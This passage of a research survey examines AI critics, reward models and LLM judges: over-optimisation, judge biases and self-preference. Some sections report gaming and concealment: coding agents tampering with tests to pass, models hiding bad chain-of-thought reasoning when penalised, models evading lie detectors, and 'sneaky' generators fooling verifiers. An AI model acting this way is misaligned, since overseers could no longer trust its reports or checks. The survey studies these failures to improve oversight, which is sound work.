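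On HotPotQA, which has questions that each require several facts, the agent MiniMax-M2.1 answered 64% of the questions correctly without the critic. Its success rate fell by about 26 points under the least harmful kind of intervention and by 29 under the worst. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, it lost 30 points or more, although that test had only 30 tasks. The other two agents, Qwen-3-8B and GLM-4.7, lost much less. On HotPotQA, Qwen lost about 2 points under the best setting and GLM lost none.

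Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps. An agent would start with a correct answer, the critic would reject it, and the agent would abandon it for an unnecessary search. The search triggered more interventions until the agent ran out of steps. Vasudev and colleagues recommend that critics wait until at least the third step.

The critic did help on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks where the agents usually failed. In a pilot with 50 tasks, Qwen succeeded 10.7% of the time. Interventions rescued about 12% of its failures and ruined about 56% of its successes, for a net gain of

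0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56 ≈ 0.047,

or 4.7 points. (Here 0.12 corresponds to rc and 0.56 to fd.) On the full set of 202 tasks, the best setting gained 2.8 points. The researchers advise teams to run a pilot like this before they deploy a critic. It is sensible advice, but 10.7% of 50 tasks is only about five successes per run, so the estimate of how many successes a critic ruins may be very rough.

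Even a perfect critic would have achieved little by intervening. When the researchers counted only interventions on runs that would otherwise fail, HotPotQA success rose by 4 to 8 points. Letting each agent try twice and always keeping the better result would have raised it by 7 to 11 points. The larger gain would require a perfect judge of finished answers, but such a judge can't disrupt a run in progress.

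### Recognising a hard task or a failing run

A critic can have a high AUROC and still be unable to identify which runs are going wrong. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give an example with two programming tasks. An agent attempts each task ten times, solving the easy one nine times and the hard one once. A predictor that does not use the agent's work at all gives every attempt at the easy task a risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the hard task a risk of 0.9. Its AUROC across all 20 attempts is 0.90. Within either task it is 0.50, no better than chance, because all ten attempts get the same score.

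Such a predictor can help someone decide which tasks deserve more computing time or a stronger model, but not whether to interrupt a particular run. In the larger collections studied, more than 99.9% of the comparisons behind the usual AUROC were between different tasks or different agents. Within a single task, monitors that judged a run early had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55. Stopping runs early became worthwhile at an AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

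This may explain part of the result with MiniMax and the other agents. Vasudev and colleagues tested their critic on tasks it had not seen in training, but it could still have learned what hard tasks look like. In one comparison on HotPotQA, Qwen succeeded 57% of the time without interventions, 51% with the critic's, and 49% when the system intervened equally often at random moments. A critic that could pick out failing runs should have beaten random timing by more than two points. However, interventions may have disrupted this agent too much for good timing to make up for it.

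### Critics that steer a search

Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Critic Can Hurt*, found similar harm in a system where a critic can't make finished work worse. The system searches for a good way to build a predictive model from a table of data, trying eight of 96 possible designs. After each trial, a language model reviews the results so far and names the next design. At the end the system keeps the best design it has tried, so a bad suggestion wastes a trial but never replaces a better result.

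With Llama-3.1-8B as the critic, the search did worse than choosing designs at random on seven of eight datasets. A typical loss was about 0.03 in AUROC, which here measures the predictive model the search produced. In the worst case, AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.93 for random search. The critic had found a good design in the first round and praised it in every later round, but kept proposing worse ones.

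Random mistakes do no harm in this kind of search, because a critic that chooses at random is the same as having no critic. A critic does harm when its mistakes all point in the same direction, away from the good designs. Du and colleagues describe this with a simple model. In a share q of rounds, the critic's suggestion is as good as the best of m random picks. In a share β, the suggestion has no chance of improving on the best design so far. In the remaining rounds the critic picks at random. Over T rounds, the search then gets the equivalent of

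T(1 + q(m − 1) − β)

random picks. The critic can help only if q(m − 1) is greater than β. Suppose that it makes a suggestion worth three random picks in a quarter of the rounds and wastes 60% of them. Eight rounds are then worth 8 × (1 + 0.5 − 0.6) = 7.2 random picks, so the search would do better without the critic. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, and nobody has measured q, m or β for a real critic.

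Stronger critics usually did less harm. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the critic, the results on six datasets were all within 0.006 of random search. But size alone didn't prevent harm, since Llama-3.3-70B did worse than random search on five of the six. The harm from the 8B critic also nearly disappeared on the three datasets where the researchers allowed 20 trials among 250 designs. Even good guidance improved results on the original set of designs by at most about 0.005, roughly a fiftieth of the worst loss.

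As a safeguard, the system chose the next design at random whenever the latest suggestion failed to improve on the best result. Across six datasets, this turned an average loss of 0.0054 relative to random search into an average gain of 0.0005.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of criticism, because the same model call both assessed the results and chose the next design, and the version without a critic used no language model at all. The harm could therefore have come from poor design choices rather than poor critiques.

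### When a model revises its own work

The easiest way to add a critic is to ask the generator to check and correct its own answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was an early warning about this approach. Du and colleagues summarise this line of research as showing that self-correction made models less accurate once they no longer had access to the right answers.

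The formula for interventions helps explain why having an answer key matters so much. If a system uses the key to choose which answers the model should revise, it never selects a correct one, so the false-alarm rate f is zero and revision can't lower accuracy. Without the key, the model also changes some correct answers to wrong ones, and a model that is usually right has more correct answers to lose.

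The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. Xu and colleagues' small model gained no accuracy from writing critiques. Vasudev and colleagues had agents write their own explanation of what might be wrong whenever a separate critic raised an alarm. On HotPotQA, Qwen's success rate was 57% without interventions, 50% with a standard warning and 54% with its own explanation. For MiniMax the figures were 64%, 37% and 25%, so the more detailed warning lowered its success rate further.

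Watts and Sokol's result is more favourable. Their generator and checkers were the same model, yet the share of wrong answers fell from 62% to 15.6%. It probably helped that the checkers saw only the problem and the final answer, not the user's insistence on a wrong one, since the model almost always solved this problem correctly without that pressure. It probably also helped that the system replaced rejected answers with fresh ones instead of asking the model to repair them. Adding six more copies of the model would have helped much less if it had been wrong because it couldn't do the mathematics.

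## Training a generator against its critic

A critic that only filters finished outputs occasionally lets a bad one through. If developers use its score as a reward, its mistakes do more damage, because training makes the generator produce more of whatever scores well, including the kinds of output the critic overrates.

Suppose a reward model serves as the critic and scores answers to everyday questions. It gives up to 10 points for accuracy, and half a point for every 100 words because longer answers in its training data were usually better. Somebody asks how long to boil an egg. At first, the generator's answers run from 50 to 150 words, so length changes a score by at most half a point. The critic works well as a filter because it nearly always picks the most accurate answer. When the generator is trained to raise its score, it soon gets the cooking time right, and after that it can gain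 points only by writing more. An answer of 1,050 words scores five points higher than an equally accurate one of 50 words. The generator will learn to pad its answers with irrelevant material, although the critic hasn't changed.

FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a system is more likely to exploit a helper model if the helper supplies its training signal than if its training has little to do with the helper's output. Researchers call the result over-optimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the stage at which a higher score from the critic means lower true quality. Over-optimisation is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

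### How quality rises and then falls

To find out when over-optimisation begins, researchers have to measure true quality many times during training, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a large reward model, whose score they defined as true quality and called the "gold" score. They used this gold model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its preferences. These smaller models were the critics. The researchers then optimised a generator against one critic at a time and checked the results with the gold model.

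They optimised in two ways. One was training by reward. The other, called best-of-n, leaves the generator alone, has it write n answers and keeps the one the critic scores highest. In both cases they measured how far the resulting answers had moved from the generator's original behaviour with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

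KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

With d as the square root of KL, these two curves fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

training by reward: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in true quality over the original generator. The constants α and β depend on the critic and on the method. At first the α term dominates and quality rises, but the β term grows faster and eventually makes quality fall. The table shows the best-of-n curve for invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

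| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The curve for training by reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times its peak distance. Once either curve falls below zero, the optimised generator is worse than the original, even though the critic's scores are still rising. Long searches with Cobbe and colleagues' answer verifier had earlier shown a similar decline.

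Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it also fit later results up to n = 60,000. Critics gave better results when they were larger or trained on more comparisons, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, critics of every size did hardly better than chance. A larger generator gained less from optimisation but, to the researchers' surprise, did not over-optimise more. They also tried a common precaution, penalising the generator for moving away from its original version. In their set-up, this had the same effect on true quality as stopping training earlier, though they warn that the result may depend on the settings.

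### Two kinds of error in a critic

The simplest explanation for a disappointing result is random error. Suppose that the critic's score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, both with a normal distribution. An answer with a high score probably has some real merit and some lucky noise. On average, the share of any extra score that reflects true quality is

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)),

where Var is the variance. If quality has a variance of 3 and noise a variance of 1, four extra points from the critic bring three points of quality. The gain is smaller than it looks, but it is always a gain, so this kind of error can't explain why quality falls.

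Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any the critic learned from. They also use length as an example, explaining that if longer answers were always better in the training data, the critic will apply that rule to lengths where it no longer holds. In the egg example, the rule was sound between 50 and 150 words but absurd at 1,050. They report that optimised models in other experiments wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

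The gold model makes the experiment affordable but is also its main weakness. It came from the same family of models as the critics, so their scores may have matched its scores more closely than they would match people's. Human raters also make their own mistakes, which a generator can learn to exploit. The researchers add that their models were too weak to manipulate a critic deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

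*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* reports that in 2024 Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in methods that train a generator directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. Leaving out the reward model therefore doesn't avoid over-optimisation, because a limited set of comparisons still stands in for quality.

### An agent that aims for a high score

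In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner made a more pessimistic argument about agents in which one part proposes plans, another part (the grader) evaluates them, and the aim is to find the plan with the highest rating. In his example, an agent is supposed to make diamonds, and its grader estimates how many each plan will produce. Any realistic grader overrates some plans, and a plan that it badly overrates can score higher than any plan it rates accurately. In Turner's view, the agent's goal is high ratings rather than diamonds, so it searches for exactly those overrated plans.

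He compares a child who wants to work hard at school with one who wants to do whatever his mother would judge to be working hard. The two behave alike while the mother understands more than the child. As the second child gets cleverer, he learns what sways her judgement and works on that.

The danger grows with the number of plans the agent considers. Suppose one plan in a million exploits a flaw in the grader and gets a higher rating than any legitimate plan can. An agent that considers 20 plans has a 0.002% chance of finding one, while an agent that considers ten million will almost certainly find one and choose it. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that could withstand an equally intelligent agent, and about 90% confident even if the grader was somewhat more intelligent than the agent.

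Several people proposed making the grader more capable along with the agent, arguing that evaluating a plan is easier than thinking of one. Turner replied that this advantage disappears when the planner knows how the evaluation works and designs plans to defeat it. Wentworth made much the same argument about adversaries.

Another reply is that real systems don't search this way. A language model proposes plans that resemble those in its training data, and a system that picks the best of a few such plans will seldom meet one that fools the grader. This reply narrows the argument more than it refutes it, since Turner also recommends agents that compare a few sensible plans and don't try to maximise a rating. One objection to his recommendation was that such agents would lose to agents that do maximise. Turner thinks the reverse, because a maximiser wastes effort defending its grader against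 its own search.

A more practical reply is that a critic that is easy to fool can be improved with more labels. If a generator exploits its critic, the exploits appear among the outputs that people review, people mark them down, and the critic learns to do the same. This seems right for faults that anybody can see, like the 1,050-word egg recipe, but it doesn't help with a plan that also fools the reviewers.

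Turner's argument also applies only to agents that pursue the evaluation itself, and he denies that training by reward necessarily produces them. A generator may learn to pursue something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known case in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and learned to run to the right. Whether a language model seeks reward has to be tested by experiment, and the paper proposes a way to measure it. Over-optimisation doesn't require a generator to seek reward, and the generators in Gao and colleagues' experiments wrote worse answers without doing so.

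### Penalties that teach a model to hide

Some critics look for signs of bad intentions, for example in a model's chain of thought. If training penalises those signs, a model can avoid the penalty either by behaving better or by no longer showing them. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that penalising models for visible bad reasoning could lead them to hide the reasoning and continue to misbehave.

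OpenAI therefore has a policy against grading the chain of thought during training, but it has accidentally broken that policy. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, a 2026 report from the company, lists several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, whose graders had access to the chain of thought in some training runs. OpenAI found no clear drop in how much a monitor can learn from the reasoning, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

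Redwood Research, in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees. The evidence makes a large effect unlikely, since access to the reasoning barely changed the graders' scores and the monitorability measure stayed about the same. But a small effect could still matter. If a model mentioned a dangerous goal in one of every thousand affected runs, and the grader lowered its score only in those runs, the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing the average over ordinary tests. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed signs of this kind at perhaps 3%. Anthropic made a similar mistake with three models, including Claude Mythos, and exposed the reasoning in 8% of training episodes.

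A reward can also make reasoning less informative indirectly. Redwood Research notes that training on final outputs alone can change the chain of thought. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) tested monitors on models trained with flawed rewards, including one based on length. Monitors that read the reasoning mostly failed to identify the resulting misbehaviour. The best score on the main measure was 0.34, where 1 is perfect, and a stronger monitor improved scores by only about 0.1 on average. On coding tasks, the monitor did well when the reasoning stayed detailed and badly when it shrank to a few uninformative phrases.

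Lie detectors raise the same problem. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave used a detector's verdicts to help decide which answers training should favour. Some of the resulting models were honest, while others still lied and evaded the detector. Honesty was more likely when the detector had high recall or training held the model close to its original behaviour, and evasion was more likely when the model explored many new answers during training.

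The egg example helps explain these conditions. If the detector catches nearly every lie, honesty is the easiest way to get a good score. A model that tries many different answers is more likely to come across a lie the detector misses, and training will then reinforce that lie. A model that has to stay close to its original behaviour has less room to move towards such lies. Cundy and Gleave also examined their detector's scores on one example in detail. The scores depended heavily on whether a reply was true, but also somewhat on irrelevant features, which a generator could learn to exploit during training.

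### Retraining the critic as the generator improves

One remedy is to keep correcting the critic. If people give low ratings to a batch of 1,050-word egg recipes, the reward model will learn that longer answers aren't always better.

Generative adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, alternate continuously between training a generator and training its critic. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the critic, called the discriminator, classifies each image as a real photograph or a fake. The discriminator trains on the latest fakes, and the generator trains to make fakes that the improved discriminator classifies as real. Ideally, the fakes become so good that the discriminator does no better than chance. In practice, the training can be unstable, and the generator may end up producing only a few kinds of image that happen to pass. Labeling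 is automatic and always correct because the program tracks which images are real, an advantage that critics of answers and plans usually lack.

For reward models, each round of correction usually needs new ratings from people. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new critic for each round, then

R(d) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

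With α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 10, the gain is about 4.2 from a single round and about 7.7 from four. More rounds help because each one starts among answers the new critic was trained on, where it is still accurate. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds β d ln 2. Retraining does not help with the random errors included in α. These gains are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that α and β stay the same from round to round. The formula can't hold for very short rounds.

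*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that developers of coding agents must keep rebuilding their critics, because every critic measures a stand-in for what the user wants and a more capable generator will find more of the differences between the two. The team says a critic should be scalable enough for training, faithful to the user's intent and hard to game, but that most existing critics meet only two of these criteria. Unit tests, for example, scale well and are fairly hard to game but cover little of the user's intent.

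Some of the team's tests were faulty before any agent tried to exploit them. One kind of task referred to private discussions that the agent couldn't open, and some tests required a typo in the output. The team built an agent that inspects each task and judges whether the tests match the instructions. Tasks that a model never solved were much more likely to be faulty, so a task that looks too hard may be faulty instead.

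The team also reviewed how its agents had passed the tests. The agents passed on 60% of attempts overall. When they retrieved an existing solution, they passed on 72%, so rewarding every pass would have encouraged this shortcut. When they tampered with the tests or the scoring system, they passed on only 41% to 47%. Tampering may still have helped, because agents may have tried it mainly on tasks they were already failing.

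The team then added the task inspector and a monitor of the agents' behaviour. Across three versions of SWE-bench, a test set of real software problems, the share of problems solved by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share solved properly rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. If both are shares of all problems, the total pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have concluded that the agent had got worse.

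This is strong evidence that a better critic can redirect training, though the team was assessing its own models. If it used the same monitor to count the cheating, any cheating the monitor missed would also have counted as proper work. The team found that critics that only read a web page's code were vulnerable to the length problem from the egg example, while a critic that opened the page in a browser and used it was more resistant. For very long tasks, the team has a critic that selects better training data than random choice does, but it has so far only proposed improving the critic and generator together continuously.

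### Answers that a weaker checker can follow

Developers can also reward correct answers more when they are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this on school mathematics problems, because rewarding only correct final answers could make a model's solutions harder to follow. They trained a small verifier together with two kinds of generator. A "helpful" generator earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" one for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. The verifier learned from both in each round, so the sneaky generator supplied the difficult examples that human raters would otherwise have had to find.

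During training, the helpful generator solved more problems and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful generator's solutions, although the training had used only a small model as the checker. This suggests some overlap between what a weak model and a hurried person can follow.

The same people got worse at judging the sneaky generator's solutions. So depending on the reward, training against a weak checker can produce explanations that are easier to verify or errors that are harder to notice. The researchers could tell the two apart because mathematics problems have known answers. Without an answer key, a developer could reward a sneaky solution by mistake.

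### Keeping some critics out of training

The remaining remedies limit what the generator can learn to exploit. OpenAI uses different checkers to train its coding models and to review code for users, as Trębacz and colleagues explain. The training checker can have extra information about the task, so it doesn't need to guess what the programmer intended, and its false alarms don't annoy users. The checker that reviews code for users has to handle vague requests and keep users' trust. If one checker did both jobs, the generator might learn to pass it by writing overcautious or oddly styled code, and the same checker would then approve that code for users.

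OpenAI's generator and reviewer are not fully separate, because they share an underlying model. The generator could therefore learn to avoid the reviewer's objections without training on them. OpenAI watches for this, but Trębacz and colleagues say there is no clean way to measure it.

A similar argument supports hiding the chain of thought from graders. A monitor that reads the reasoning is useful only while the model has no incentive to tailor its reasoning to the monitor. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to document the safety of a large reinforcement learning run before continuing it. According to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, the company's guidelines include a rule that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calls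 the guidelines early and expects them to change.

The rule against grading a model's reasoning removes the most direct pressure on it, but the accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show that a company can break the rule for months without noticing. Training on outputs can also still affect the reasoning indirectly. OpenAI already had such a policy when it reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, so the policy may not be enough to keep reasoning informative. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that OpenAI evaluates monitorability during training as well as before release, which could at least reveal a decline while developers can still stop the run.

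## Bias and shared blind spots

Random mistakes tend to cancel out when a critic judges many outputs or when several critics vote, but biased mistakes don't, because they lean in one direction. A critic can be biased in at least three ways. It can respond to surface features such as an answer's length, be lenient towards work by the same or a similar model, or make more mistakes about some groups of people than about others. A remedy for one bias may not help with the others.

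Much of the evidence comes from *judges*, language models that compare two answers or rank several. Developers use them to rank models and choose training data.

### Order, length and format

Researchers test whether order affects a judge's verdict by showing it two answers, then swapping them and asking again. An early study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice and asked three judges to pick the better answer. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of pairs. The first version of Claude did so for only 24%, and for 75% it chose whichever answer came first. The test was hard because even people could not always tell the answers apart.

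To measure the effect of length, the researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and had GPT-4 add a reworded copy of the list, so that five items became ten with no new information. Claude and GPT-3.5 each rated the padded answer higher in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%.

The order of the two answers still affects newer models' verdicts. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same verdict in both orders for 87% of pairs, Gemma 4 for 84% and gpt-oss-120b for 80%. The pairs came from a website where people compare chatbots, and the answers probably differed more than those in the 2023 test, so some of the apparent improvement may come from easier pairs.

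Open models from 2024 did much worse. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), swapping the answers reversed the verdict for 55.4% of pairs. Random inconsistency alone can't explain this. If a judge picks a particular answer with probability p regardless of order, two independent verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) concludes that order effects are now negligible, but tested them with pairs of identical answers. Judges from 2023 also rated identical answers as ties, yet still failed on similar ones. Soumik's results on format and length are more informative. The scores below give the share of pairs in which a judge chose the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the other, so zero means no overall preference.

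| Judge | Formatted over plain | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

The formatted and plain answers had the same content. Two people who compared 30 of these pairs chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The length scores come from only 50 pairs, so the two small negative values could be due to chance. The judges did take some account of content. When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, they chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that padding also had more effect than order on judges that handle both images and text.

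### Swaps, warnings and self-critique

The usual remedy for order effects is to ask in both orders and count a win only if the verdicts agree. This doubles the number of calls and loses information. With Awuni and colleagues' judges, more than half of the pairs would become ties, including some in which one answer was better. Choosing the order at random requires no extra calls and works on average over many comparisons, but any single verdict may still depend on the order. Zheng and colleagues also tried giving GPT-4 three examples of good judgements. The share of consistent verdicts rose from 65% to 77.5%, though consistent verdicts can still be wrong, and each call cost four times as much.

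Soumik compared several remedies by how often the judges agreed with human preferences on 400 pairs. The best combined swapping with a list of five criteria and written reasoning. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 11.5 percentage points to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5 points to 71.0%. Flash therefore did as well as Claude at about a fifteenth of the cost per comparison. The gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were too small to rule out chance. Written reasoning alone, which unlike swapping needs no second call, raised Claude's agreement by 7.3 points.

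Yin and colleagues tested whether a judge can correct its own bias. In most of their tests, the judge chose between a right answer and a wrong one that had some irrelevant appeal, such as an invented academic reference or a more confident tone. One remedy was to warn the judge about the bias in advance. The other, which they call self-debiasing, was to have the judge give a verdict, write a critique of whether bias influenced it, and then decide again. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer.

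| Judge | Wrong answer has | No remedy | Warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | invented authority | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | invented authority | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | invented authority | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | extra length | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | extra length | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | extra length | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% |

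Self-critique improved 20 of 21 results across seven kinds of bias and three models. The paper's abstract also claims "consistent improvements" from warnings, but warnings lowered seven of the 21 results, including the formatting result for every model. All seven drops were under two points and may be due to chance, since the paper reports both 91.8% and 92.6% for what appears to be the same condition.

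Warnings worked better against false authority. Claude initially made 106 mistakes on this test. Self-critique corrected 28 of them, and a warning corrected 62. When self-critique failed, Claude typically identified the reference as invented and the claim as false, but still found no bias in its original verdict.

Self-critique requires a second pass for every judgement, and it works best when somebody already knows which bias to look for. On the length test, Claude's accuracy rose from 94.0% to 98.6% when the prompt named the bias, but only to 94.8% when the prompt asked it to consider "any systematic bias". On the authority test, accuracy reached 84.4% with the specific prompt and 80.8% with the general one. Yin and colleagues call the general prompt nearly as effective, which is true for order and sentiment but not for length and authority. A separate model trained to detect bias was less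 reliable. Although its training had covered order effects, its feedback made all three judges less consistent when the answers were swapped, and Gemma's consistency fell from 84% to 60%.

These results are better than the earlier ones on models that revise their own reasoning. Yin and colleagues suggest that a biased judge often has the knowledge it needs but doesn't use it. Their new tests use factual questions with clear answers. Self-critique should help much less when the judge doesn't know the answer or the task has no single right answer.

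### Judging one's own answers

A model's leniency towards its own work is harder to measure, since a judge may prefer its own answer because it is better. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), three models compared their summaries of news articles with summaries by people and by other models. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and the better a model became at this, the more strongly it preferred them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same trend. This suggests that recognition contributes to the preference, but the researchers note that the correlation doesn't prove it.

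If a judge can recognise its own writing, hiding the names of the models won't remove the effect. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested this with eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model answered 620 questions from doctors and then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

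D = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the judge that wrote it.

D is the number of places higher a judge ranks its own answer than the other judges do on average. If the others place an answer fifth on average and its own judge places it third, D is 2. The average D was 1.22, and all eight judges favoured their own answers. The effect was about half as large for conversations with simulated patients. Revealing the models' names reduced it by only 0.09 places. Self-preference also persisted when judges used scoring criteria, and *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found the same with detailed criteria.

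*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the earlier evidence that models favor their own answers reflects uncertainty. A model that got a question wrong may also be unable to tell which of two answers is right, and it will then often choose its own wrong answer by chance. The paper controls for this by replacing that answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On one set of requests, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own inferior answer 39.1% of the time, only 6.8 percentage points more often than it chose other models' inferior answers.

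In replications of four earlier studies with this control, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results lost statistical significance. The remaining self-preference may matter more for stronger judges. On the same set of requests, it was about zero or slightly negative for the three smallest Qwen 2.5 models, but 11.9 points for the largest one tested, which has 32 billion parameters.

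Uncertainty is a poor explanation for Ansari and colleagues' result. Judges that ranked at random would place weak models' answers too high and strong models' answers too low, but all eight judges raised their own answers. D can still be positive without favouritism. A model that has learned the wrong dose of a drug will write that dose in its answer and then rank the answer highly. A model may also write in the style it rates most highly. D doesn't use doctors' rankings, so the model's own judge could sometimes be right and the others wrong.

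In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of written answers, which removed most of the influence of writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made each selection. But labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. Hiding authorship is therefore worth doing because it takes almost no effort, but it won't remove a preference for familiar writing.

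### Judges of the same family

Many leaderboards avoid self-preference by using a judge that isn't among the models being ranked. This doesn't help if the judge is closely related to one of them. Awuni and colleagues tested four families of models, with a different model from each family as the judge, so no judge scored its own answers.

Every judge favoured its own model family, by between 3.4 and 8.4 points, when the researchers compared its scores for that family's answers with the other judges' scores for the same answers. Comparing a judge's scores for its own family with its scores for other families gives a misleading result. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% of the available points and other families' answers 50.1% on average, which makes it look impartial, but the other three judges gave Yi's answers only 42.1%, 7.6 points less than the Yi judge did. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's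 answers 62.0% and the others 46.0%, an apparent bias of 16 points. The other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly, at 54.4%, so the Qwen judge scored them only 7.6 points higher than the other judges did.

Familiar wording may explain part of this effect. The judges assigned roughly twice as high a probability to each word fragment in answers from their own family as in other answers. Accounting for this difference reduced the measured effect by 61%, though the analysis doesn't establish that familiarity was the cause.

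Family names are only a rough guide to how similar two models are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity by shared mistakes. They began with an existing measure,

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If each model is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, k is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The researchers refined the measure so that two different wrong answers count as disagreement.

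Nine judge models marked answers by 39 models, and each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B, which was more accurate on the same questions in multiple-choice form. Among 130 models, the more accurate ones made mistakes more similar to one another's, even when they came from different developers. These are correlations on multiple-choice tests, and newer models may behave differently.

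A judge can also miss more errors in its own work than in other models' work. *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could find wrong steps in reasoning about sound recordings. A typical error was to mention a sound that wasn't in the recording. Six of the models had written some of the reasoning, and four of these did worse on their own reasoning than on other models'. The gap was largest for Qwen3-Omni and Step-Audio-R1, which were also the best critics among the six. Phi-4-Multimodal and a Gemma 3n model did better on their own.

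Zhao and colleagues suggest that the same flawed assumption may affect a model both when it reasons and when it checks. That is plausible, but the comparison has the same weakness as the obvious calculation for Yi, because the model's own reasoning and other models' reasoning are different material. Strong generators' mistakes may be harder for any critic to find, as Zhou and colleagues found in mathematics. A fairer test would compare several critics on the same reasoning.

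### When two critics miss the same fault

Adding a second critic seems like an easy remedy, but its value depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose that each critic misses a share m of bad outputs. If their misses are independent, both miss a given fault with probability m². The correlation between their misses is

ρ = (P(both miss) − m²) / (m(1 − m)),

because the numerator is the covariance and m(1 − m) is the variance of each critic's misses. Rearranging gives

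P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m).

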